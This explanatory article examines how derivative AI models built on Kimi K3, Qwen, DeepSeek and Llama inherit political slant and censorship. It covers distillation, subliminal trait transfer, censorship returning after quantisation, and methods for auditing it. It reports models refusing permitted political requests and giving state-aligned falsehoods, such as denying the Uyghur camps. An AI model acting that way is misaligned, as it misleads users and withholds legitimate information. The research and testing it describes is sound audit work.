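# Responsibility for inherited behaviour in AI models built on another developer's release

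## Derivative models and the parties who make, host and use them

A derivative model is an AI model that someone has made from another model, called its base model, instead of training a new one from scratch. Training a large language model from scratch takes more money and computing power than most companies have, so a company that wants a chatbot for lawyers, or for speakers of a small language, often downloads a model that another organisation has released and modifies it. It does this because the derivative keeps most of the base model's abilities. The derivative can also keep the base model's refusals, values and slant, meaning a consistent tilt in what a model says, omits or declines to discuss on contested subjects. No common standard specifies who must test for these inherited traits or who must correct them.

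A released language model is a very large file of numbers. The model converts text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, a kind of parameter, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026). An engineer who wanted to change what the model says about Taiwan would find no line on the subject to edit in that file.

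Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, use "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone may download, use and modify for free, and note that few developers also release the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. There are exceptions, such as the Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code. But someone who modifies a model ordinarily has all of its weights and little or none of the text it was trained on.

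### Ways of making a derivative

Fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with the answers the developer wants. Developers also fine-tune by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Continued pretraining is further training on a much larger body of ordinary text, for instance to improve the Japanese of a model that is strong in English and Chinese.

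Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers train an adapter instead, usually by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights frozen. For example, a table of weights W with 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns holds 49 million numbers. The developer trains two smaller tables, B (7,000 rows by 64 columns) and A (64 rows by 7,000 columns), and the model then computes with W + BA. Together B and A hold 896,000 numbers, under 2% of the original, and 64 is called the adapter's rank. Adding BA can change every entry of the combined table, but only in 64 independent directions, and the original W remains part of the sum.

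In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to reproduce them. The developer does not need the teacher's weights. The student may have a different design and a different originator (the organisation that trained and released the base model), so a model can be built on one company's weights and trained on another company's outputs.

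Merging combines the weights of several models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across the models. Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Kimi K3's download averages about four and a half bits per weight; at sixteen bits, a common uncompressed format, it would take up about 5.6 terabytes. People who quantise a model generally don't want to change its answers, but the result is still a derivative, and others build on it. By mid-2026 the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, was Unsloth, an account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune copies of other organisations' models. A fine-tune of an Unsloth copy of a model from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, already has three links in its lineage.

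### How many derivatives there are

Most of the available counts come from Hugging Face. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, reports that 39% of all fine-tuned models created there in the first half of 2025 were based on Alibaba's Qwen family. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of new fine-tuned or derivative models in September 2025 were built on Chinese base models. Their wording could also mean that the models were made in China, but the chart behind the figure sorts models by the region of the base model, and The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports the figure in that sense.

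Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counted over 100,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its report of 14 August, which Constellation Research quotes, with 180 to 210 more added each day. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives and Meta's had about 58,000, by the ratio in the same report. Hugging Face's next report, at the end of November, put Qwen above 170,000, roughly in line with the summer's daily rate, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (*Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026). Alibaba claims over 300,000 in a statement that Fortune (2026) published the day after the August report, but it may be counting models on other platforms.

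Downloads show the same pattern. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads and American developers had 15.8%. A year later, Stan reported a Chinese share of 41% in *Hugging Face CEO* (2026).

Most of the 170,000 models are probably experiments that almost nobody runs. On Hugging Face, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of the August report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). The counts also miss models that are never published. A company can download a base model once, modify it in private and serve the result to millions of people, and Meinhardt and colleagues stress that no central source has complete information.

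Large models are a special case because few organisations can afford to train one. According to Wallstreetcn's account of a Hugging Face report, most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, quantisations, format conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models. It is debatable which models belong in that group. Wallstreetcn lists Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, as an American original, while the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, citing the same report, gives it as an example of models that build on Chinese ones or use artefacts from Chinese labs. Both could be right if the company trained its own weights and used a Chinese model's outputs as some of its training material.

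Derivatives can inherit behaviour from a model made in any country. Many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's Llama, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, and Google's and Meta's models together have about 140,000 derivatives. Most of the evidence on inherited slant concerns Chinese models because so many developers now build on them and because the Chinese state has an explicit policy on what their output should be.

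### One product from originator to user

Harvey is an American company that sells AI software to law firms. For years it routed its customers' work through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Moonshot AI, Harvey introduced its own model, Tenet, as a research preview on 20 August 2026. Tenet is a derivative of Kimi K3.

Moonshot AI, the originator of Kimi K3, chose the text the model learned from and decided which answers to reward in training. It knows things about both that nobody further down the chain can look up. It can change its next release but not the copies others have already downloaded, and it does not see what people do with them. It can still set conditions through the licence. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Kimi K3's licence permits derivatives, but a company that offers the model as a service and takes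 more than $20 million in any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Harvey's revenue runs at over $350 million a year. Other Chinese originators set fewer conditions. Alibaba released Qwen3, and DeepSeek released its R1 model, under standard licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution. According to Colville and colleagues, the loose licences common among Chinese open models do not require a company to disclose which base its product uses.

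The modifier is Harvey, working with Fireworks AI, a company that rents out training and serving infrastructure. Harvey says it trained a rank-64 adapter across the whole of Kimi K3 by reinforcement learning, on about 1,750 invented legal matters, using roughly 150 Nvidia B300 processors for two months. In each task the model received a short request of the kind a partner might send, searched a folder of case documents and wrote a memo or a contract. A grader then checked the work against an expert rubric of about fifty pass-or-fail points. Harvey tried several models as the grader and chose Kimi 2.6, which is also Moonshot's. Moonshot's models therefore influenced Tenet both as its base and as its grader, although the rubrics limited the grader's influence.

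The training improved the model's legal work, as Harvey wanted. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet met every criterion on 19.7% of the held-out tasks in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, against 10.8% for the unmodified Kimi K3. But the reward covered only legal work. If Kimi K3 has a slant on Chinese politics, nothing in the training would have discouraged it, and Harvey's published tests would not detect it because they measure legal and professional skill. This is not evidence that Tenet has such a slant. A lawyer reviewing leases would probably never find out whether it does, but one preparing an asylum claim for someone from Xinjiang might.

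Download sites and serving platforms both host models. A download site such as Hugging Face stores the base model's files and any description the uploader wrote. It can label or remove a repository, but it cannot recall downloaded copies or see derivatives that stay private. A serving platform such as Fireworks AI runs the modified model and handles requests. Fireworks AI also offers training, so a customer can train a model and put it into production on the same platform. It therefore has more technical access to a derivative than a download site does, though the customer decides what to train for.

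The deployer is the organisation that puts the model in front of users. Harvey is a deployer as well as a modifier, and a law firm that rolls Tenet out to its staff is arguably a deployer too. The firm can write instructions, restrict the tasks and check the output, but it would not normally see the weights. It depends on what The Next Web describes as a chain of documentation that begins in Beijing to know what went into the model. Airbnb is also a deployer, and its chief executive has defended the company's use of Qwen in its customer service chatbot as "fast and cheap", according to Global Times.

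In a product like Harvey's, it may be hard to say which model wrote the answer a user sees. Harvey has also trained derivatives of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and of a small Qwen model, each for a narrower job. Harvey says Tenet can pass tasks to such specialised models.

### Inherited and added behaviour

Inherited behaviour is behaviour that a derivative model gets from its base or teacher model and that the modifier did not choose. In a clear case from one of Colville and colleagues' tests, a derivative model from the Japanese company Abeja described itself as developed by Alibaba Cloud, which Abeja is very unlikely to have wanted.

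Added behaviour, which the modifier put in, can be just as political as inherited behaviour. Colville and colleagues refer to documented cases in India, Malaysia and the UAE of local adaptations of Chinese models that censor human rights content or promote a restricted definition of those rights. Where a local developer made that choice, it would be wrong to blame the base model's developer for the answer.

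The obvious way to distinguish inherited behaviour from behaviour introduced later is to ask the base model and the derivative the same question. If both give the same slanted answer, the derivative probably inherited it. If only the derivative does, the slant arose after the download, though the modifier may not have intended it, since training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on another.

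The comparison is fair only if both models run under the same conditions. On APEX-Agents, a test of corporate legal work, Kimi K3 has a published score of 58.8% and Tenet scored 74.0%. But Harvey ran Tenet inside its own software, where the unmodified Kimi K3 scored 67.5%. More than half of the apparent gain from training therefore came from the software. A comparison of political answers could mislead in the same way if, for instance, one model had a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) that told it to be neutral and the other had none.

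In a middle case, a modifier learns that the base model has a slant, decides that this does not matter for the product, and ships it. The slant still comes from the base model, but whether the modifier has "chosen" it is a question about responsibility that comparing outputs cannot settle.

Colville and colleagues focus on one kind of inherited behaviour, information guidance, which is the Chinese state's policy of steering public opinion by selecting, framing and withholding information. They report that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove it, and that the time and cost of retraining discourage a thorough attempt. In practice, only the developer of the derivative is left to do this work. The originator has trained the model to suit its own regulators. The licence may not require anyone to name the base, and users who do not know the base have no reason to ask about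 its behaviour. The developer can change the weights, but did not choose the original training data, usually cannot inspect it, and may be a small company with no expertise in Chinese politics. It remains an open question whether the developer alone should have the duty to find and correct inherited behaviour, or whether the originator, the host or the deployer should share it.

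## How a base model's slant is formed and how it passes to derivatives

How hard it is to remove an inherited slant depends partly on how the base model acquired it. A slant can come from either of the two broad stages of training a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, which covers everything after that, the developer uses chosen examples and graded attempts to turn the text predictor into an assistant with a certain manner and certain limits.

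### Slant from the pretraining text

A model can learn a slant from its pretraining text without its developer intending it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced how this happens with Chinese state media. The Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts articles that newspapers across China print as ordinary news. The researchers gathered 530,694 of these articles, added 198,872 from a state-backed study app, and searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from web crawls. About 3.1 million pages matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese pages and roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer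 who blocked those sites would still train on most of the material.

To find out what such text does to a model, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three Chinese collections. These were news scripted by the government, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web pages. Each version then went through ordinary post-training in English. The researchers gave every version 144 prompts about China, in Chinese, and compared its answers with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if the extra text had made no difference.

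Writing in Chinese may be friendlier to China even without state involvement, and all three collections pushed the answers in Beijing's direction. But the scripted articles pushed them furthest. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 random web pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

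The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, whose text shares some of the units that models split Chinese into. Commercial models show a similar dependence on language. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, and picked the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that were not about China. Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, GPT and Claude models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English.

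The comparisons of commercial models are correlational, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how closely the Llama experiment resembles commercial training. They also added the state text at the very end of pretraining, where it probably had more influence than if it had been mixed in from the start. Still, the Llama result shows that the mechanism works. It also means that a derivative of an American model can inherit a pro-Beijing slant, mainly in Chinese, that the American originator never chose either.

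### Slant from post-training

Chinese developers have legal reasons to shape their models' answers directly. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbid content that would "incite the splitting of the country" (quoted in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, 2026). Article 17 of the Measures calls for a security assessment. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, gave companies testable requirements in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as setting a clear standard for that assessment. A national standard with the same title, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China (2025), took effect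 on 1 November 2025.

The national standard lists 31 risks. Many, such as privacy violations and discrimination, are familiar anywhere, but the first group covers violations of core socialist values and includes separatism and "harming the national image". The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. It also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. According to the compliance guide by Tech Jack Solutions, testers sample 300 questions from each of these two banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

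The bank of questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A company therefore cannot pass by training its model to refuse everything about Chinese politics. The model has to answer many such questions without harming the national image, and the simplest way to achieve this is to train it on approved answers.

DeepSeek's R1 mostly behaves this way. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 gave a stock pro-government answer to 97.3% of them and refused the other 2.7% outright. This fits the rules, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained R1 to meet them.

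The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. Read literally, the 90% threshold therefore applies to the model itself, and the standard suggests safety fine-tuning as one way to meet it. Because the standard applies to services, a company could in principle satisfy a regulator by filtering what its chatbot shows to users. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that a filter in the provider's service affects only that service, whereas a restriction in the weights carries over to every copy and fine-tune. Naseh and colleagues found the censorship in the copy of R1 that people download and run themselves.

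The standard also covers pretraining text. Developers may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". A Chinese originator that follows the rule will therefore leave out some critical writing before post-training begins. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly originators follow it. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies release models.

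There is some evidence that post-training accounts for much of the slant in Chinese models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took a pretrained-only version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained it on harmless text until its activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, matched those of the finished chat version. The activations also matched on other subjects, but they remained far apart on China-sensitive prompts. The same procedure on a pair of Llama 2 models left no such gap. So Qwen's post-training specifically changed how the model processes those subjects.

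DeepSeek's models provide similar evidence. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the prompts that Naseh and colleagues had collected. They had selected prompts that R1 censors, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the models. But the models are closely related, and the gap is large enough that something in R1's later training probably widened it.

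American post-training can also leave political restrictions in the weights. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reported for Fortune that Meta's Oversight Board had tested ten commercial models with requests for political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% about freer ones, even though the testers were in Australia. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and produced all five about Donald Trump. Meta probably did not intend to protect Xi. One refusal included the explanation that criticising leaders can be illegal in China, which suggests that the model applied a general rule about obeying local law too broadly. Developers who build on Maverick may inherit this behaviour.

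### Fine-tuning and continued pretraining

Topics that are absent from a modifier's new data tend to keep their old behaviour because of how training works. For each training example, the software calculates how to nudge every weight so that the wanted answer becomes more likely. Call this list of nudges g(z) for a training example z. For some other question x, let g(x) be the list of nudges that would most increase the probability of the model's present answer. After a small training step of size η on z, the log-probability of the present answer to x changes by roughly

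η × g(x)·g(z)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the two lists mostly involve different weights, or if the products cancel out, the sum is close to zero and the old answer survives. A contract-drafting exercise like Harvey's and a question about Tiananmen Square probably have little in common beyond grammar and tone.

Training on one subject sometimes changes behaviour on another, because the sum is rarely exactly zero and small effects can add up over thousands of steps. By default, though, behaviour on the other subject persists, and two of the experiments above support this. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, harmless text was enough to reproduce the effects of post-training on other subjects, but not on China. In the Llama 2 experiment, the existing slant remained in the Chinese answers after English post-training.

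A modifier can also remove one part of an inherited behaviour and leave the rest. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* examines "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to remove the internal direction that produces refusals. They stop refusing but keep a bias about Taiwan that varies with the script the question is written in. A developer who only checks for refusals would miss this bias.

Continued pretraining uses so much text that some of it will probably touch on the sensitive subjects, which gives it a better chance of overwriting an old slant and also of adding a new one. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, and even their random sample of Chinese web pages made the model more favourable to Beijing. A company using ordinary web text to improve an American model's Chinese could easily do the same by accident, and the base model's originator would then not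 be the source of the slant.

The slant varies with the language of the prompt. Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts and found that R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The censorship carries over, in weaker form, to languages that DeepSeek probably gave little attention in post-training. Continued pretraining on Japanese text would therefore probably change the Japanese answers most and leave more of the old slant in Chinese and English. This is a guess based on the spillover results, and it would be worth testing on the many Japanese models built on Qwen.

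### Distillation

The first question about distillation is whether the teacher's slant appears in the outputs the student copies. Two experiments produced seemingly opposite results on this question.

Naseh and colleagues mixed a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan into a set of 1,000 reasoning examples that other researchers had used for distillation. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture and tested it on 200 other Taiwan prompts. With 10 censored examples, about 1% of the data, the model censored 82% of its answers, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When the 10 examples were plain refusals with identical wording, the rate rose from 82% to 98.5%.

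The student also began to censor other sensitive Chinese subjects that the injected examples had not mentioned. Its ordinary abilities hardly changed. On MATH 500, a mathematics benchmark, it scored 84.6% with no censored examples and 81.2% with 30, and on a set of hard science questions it did slightly better with 30. A developer who ran only the usual benchmarks would not have noticed the censorship.

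One limitation of the experiment is that the student, Qwen2.5, was itself a Chinese model. Its own post-training may have prepared it to pick up this behaviour quickly, and Naseh and colleagues did not repeat the test with a non-Chinese student. A Western student would probably learn it too, since fine-tuning on examples is the normal way to teach a behaviour, but it might need more than 30 examples.

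CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reported the opposite result in July 2026. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the work on Hacker News, under the username cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash and the student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CTGT trained the student on financial reasoning, then gave both models 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a subject concerning China with a comparable one elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. This let CTGT distinguish reluctance to discuss China from reluctance to discuss atrocities in general. Four AI models from different American companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human scores.

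On the core political pairs, the teacher's treatment of the Chinese subject and its counterpart differed by 45 points. Every student's gap was within one point of its base model's. In an example from Semafor, which first reported the study, the DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student's was that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

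Differences in training data explain most of the contradiction. Naseh and colleagues included censored answers in theirs, while CTGT's contained nothing sensitive about China. Several people on Hacker News objected that this made CTGT's result trivial, since a finance dataset contains no censorship to learn. Gorlla replied that most companies distil for this kind of narrow task, and another commenter noted that the absence of political material was the point of the test. This seems right, because if CTGT had included censored answers, nobody could have told whether the student had simply copied them. But the result does not support the general claim in the post's title, which does not mention finance.

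CTGT has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells distilled models to companies in regulated industries, and Gorlla told Semafor that fear of inherited censorship is one reason such companies hesitate. According to Semafor, CTGT's own products do not use Chinese models, so the company does not profit directly from a finding that censorship did not transfer. It could still benefit if the finding made its customers less worried. CTGT published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can check the work. Semafor notes that the study covers only one pair of models and does not establish why the censorship did not transfer.

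DeepSeek's own distilled models fall between the two experiments. DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1. Naseh and colleagues found these models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts. Most of the censored answers concerned Tiananmen Square, and the researchers think a few censored samples may have slipped into the training data.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, reported a less reassuring result for the largest of the six, which DeepSeek built on Llama 3.3 70B. The model refused requests about Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, among other topics, while the original Llama model did not. To find these topics, the researchers started the model's reasoning for it with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics" and collected the topics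 it named. They checked separately whether it refused requests about them.

Naseh and colleagues took most of their prompts from Reddit and Twitter posts, whereas Rager and colleagues searched for refusals and had the model write its own test requests. These methods could give different results because a model can answer nearly all ordinary questions and still refuse some topics under the right conditions. But the methods probably don't explain the whole difference, because about a thousand of Naseh and colleagues' prompts were direct questions about sensitive subjects. Until someone runs both tests on the same copy of the model, the safest reading is that some censorship passed into a Llama model through distillation, but that nobody knows how much.

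Few developers distil on finance alone. General-purpose training data covers many subjects, and its creators often generate it with a cheap, good model. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* reports that NVIDIA's model card for one of its models lists post-training data generated with models from Chinese developers. NVIDIA says it tested that model for unwanted bias only in English. Naseh and colleagues' result suggests that slanted answers on one subject could be enough to pass the slant on to a model trained on such a dataset, even if they made up only 1% of the data.

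### Subliminal learning

Deleting every example that touches on China would prevent direct copying, but it may not be enough. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for an animal, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that could refer to the animal and fine-tuned a second model on the numbers. The second model developed the same preference, an effect they called subliminal learning.

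They also proved a theorem that explains part of it. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student begin as identical copies. The teacher then takes a small training step d, a list of changes to its weights, which gives it the trait. On any input, its outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output moves when each weight moves. The student trains to copy the teacher's outputs. One small step of this training, if it minimises the squared difference, changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see which way the student has moved relative to the teacher, multiply its change by d, entry by entry, and add up:

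d·(JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, gets no closer. This holds whatever the inputs are about, whether they are number sequences or questions about bond prices.

The proof depends on the teacher and student sharing the same starting weights. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different table, K, and the product becomes d·(KᵀJd), which can be positive or negative. The two models' outputs also differ in many ways unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the same point informally. The teacher's internal structure turns a bias into a faint distortion of its outputs, and only a student with much the same structure can turn the distortion back into the bias. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer in their experiments between models with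 independent starting weights.

This would reconcile the two distillation experiments. Naseh and colleagues' student learned from explicit examples, which doesn't require a shared starting point. CTGT's student had neither explicit examples nor a shared starting point, so it learned nothing. Gorlla gives this explanation himself, but later work has made it less certain.

The theorem shows that a shared start is sufficient under certain conditions, but not that it is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it isn't. They repeated the number experiment with small open models whose starting weights, training data and design they could vary. When teacher and student came from the same model, the student showed a stronger preference than every untreated control in 97% of runs, and in those runs the probability of naming the animal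 typically rose by 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, the student beat every control in 19% of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. Between two different designs, Pythia and OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Transfer between unrelated models was therefore real but usually tiny, at least through numbers.

Transfer occurred more consistently in another kind of distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. With this method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. CTGT describes its method in similar terms, as training on the student's attempts with a penalty for departing from the teacher's probabilities. A difference in starting weights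 is therefore not enough to explain why CTGT's student did not pick up the teacher's slant.

The derivation above suggests another explanation. If DeepSeek's training on Chinese politics barely altered how V4 Flash handles finance questions, then Jd is close to zero on those questions and there is almost nothing to pass on. A taboo on particular subjects may affect fewer kinds of output than a general fondness for owls. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that transfer fell sharply when they removed animal names from the probabilities that the student learned from, so words close to the trait had carried much of the signal. Chinese political terms would have little chance to appear in a finance dataset. CTGT's training sets may also have been too small, with 176 examples of one kind and 181 of another, according to a passage from its write-up that a commenter quoted. Their size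 may matter less than it seems, since Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the full effect from a few hundred texts reused many times.

Most of Tang and colleagues' detailed experiments used models with 160 million parameters, under a hundredth of the size of those in commercial use, and tested preferences for animals, trees and colours. Their numbers should not be read as estimates for political slant. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic trait in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They altered the internal activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained student models on harmless outputs from the altered models, and tested the students on 100 harmful requests. With Llama 2, the transfer ratio reached 0.25 to 0.32 once the alteration passed a threshold, meaning the student picked up roughly a quarter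 to a third of the teacher's change.

Training on ordinary prose may transfer traits between unrelated models better than training on numbers does. The post *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes fine-tuning OLMo-3-32B, an open American model, on answers by other models. After training on answers from one of Anthropic's Claude models, OLMo called itself Claude in 52.8% of samples, compared with 2.8% after training on human-written answers. Answers from DeepSeek-V3 had little effect. Similar transfer may explain some cases where a derivative names the wrong maker, although there is a simpler explanation for Abeja's model, which Abeja built on Qwen.

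Tang and colleagues found that some models pass traits on well but absorb them badly, while others do the reverse, so a failure to transfer between two models is weak evidence about other pairs. The most useful experiment still to be done would train a student on data with no political content, generated by a Chinese teacher descended from the same base. The theorem applies most directly to that combination. Many developers use this combination when they distil a large Qwen model into a fine-tune of a small one, although models of different sizes do not strictly share starting weights. Gorlla says that CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student next.

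### Quantisation and merging

Rager and colleagues claim that compressing a model can bring back censorship. They examined the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, a DeepSeek model that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove its censorship. At full precision, the model answered questions about Tiananmen Square and other sensitive subjects. Stored at eight bits per weight, it refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version did not refuse. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision version but was serving the compressed one to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

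A likely explanation comes from research on unlearning, which means training a model to forget something. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest point on a fixed grid. If retraining moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, a grid with steps of 0.1 rounds both values to 0.5, and the change is lost. Retraining designed to preserve a model's abilities tends to make many changes this small. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports a case in which quantising a model brought back about 89% of the knowledge that training had suppressed, and attributes this to rounding.

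Rounding is a less certain explanation for R1 1776. An eight-bit grid has 256 points and a four-bit grid only 16, so rounding to eight bits should erase far fewer changes. Rager and colleagues did not test the mechanism. They studied only one retrained model, so their finding is good evidence that compression can undo a correction but weak evidence of how often it does. It also makes responsibility hard to assign, because the person who quantises a model on Hugging Face often doesn't know the person who corrected it and would have no reason to check its answers about Tiananmen Square.

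Merging could weaken a correction in a comparable way. Suppose that two developers fine-tune the same base model, with weights W. One of them removes a slant by adding changes C, and the other improves the model's coding by adding changes D. The average of the two models is

W + ½C + ½D

Averaging a corrected model equally with its uncorrected original produces a model that contains all of the original weights but only half of the correction. Behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights, so half of the correction might remove most of the slant or almost none of it. Whoever merges the models would have to test the result to find out.

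## How to test a derivative model for inherited slant

A tester can check a derivative for inherited slant by putting the same questions to the derivative, its base model and at least one unrelated model, then comparing the answers. Most of the effort goes into choosing the questions and deciding which answers count as slanted.

### Topics and prompts

A tester who asks only about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan will miss a lot. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material removed by Chinese censors. The authorities had suppressed at least one article on each topic. The largest group, with 103 topics, was Covid-19 and public health. A list like this depends less on a foreign researcher's guesses about what censors object to.

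The test should also cover topics outside China. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. According to the institute's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, Kimi switched to Chinese government messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

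The list should also fit the product and the originator. A legal tool needs questions about asylum claims, for example, and a model built on Llama might need some about Meta. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked Meta's chatbot and several other models 50 questions about Meta. The chatbot's answers stood out from the rest but those of the open-weight Llama 4 did not, so a developer who builds on Llama 4 probably doesn't inherit that slant.

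A prompt's wording makes a large difference. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models that accept images as well as text, seven of them Chinese. They counted an answer as state-aligned framing if it advanced the government's official account. The models did this in 36.5% of answers when asked to introduce a named person or event, but in 9.8% when asked to describe a picture of the same subject. A tester should therefore include open questions that invite an account of events, and should word each one neutrally, as a supporter of Beijing might, and as a critic might.

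### Controls, languages and running conditions

A control prompt has the same form as a sensitive one but concerns a subject on which the base model has no known slant. Without controls, a tester can't distinguish political censorship from general caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often nineteen models comply with requests based on benign claims and requests based on claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign requests and 18% of the China-critical ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the benign requests and 83% of the China-critical ones, so its refusals seem to reflect caution about politics in general.

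Controls work best when they closely match the sensitive prompts. Qiu and colleagues' 20 controls included the death of Queen Elizabeth II and the 2023 Maui wildfires, and their wording left out the reference to China that every sensitive prompt contained, so a difference between the two sets could come from the sensitive subject or from the mention of China. CTGT's pairs of Chinese and foreign subjects match much better. But CEIAS found that a model can recite Beijing's positions when asked about minorities in another country. In that case, a matched control can also draw slanted answers, and the gap between sensitive prompts and controls will look too small, so it would be sensible to include some bland controls as well.

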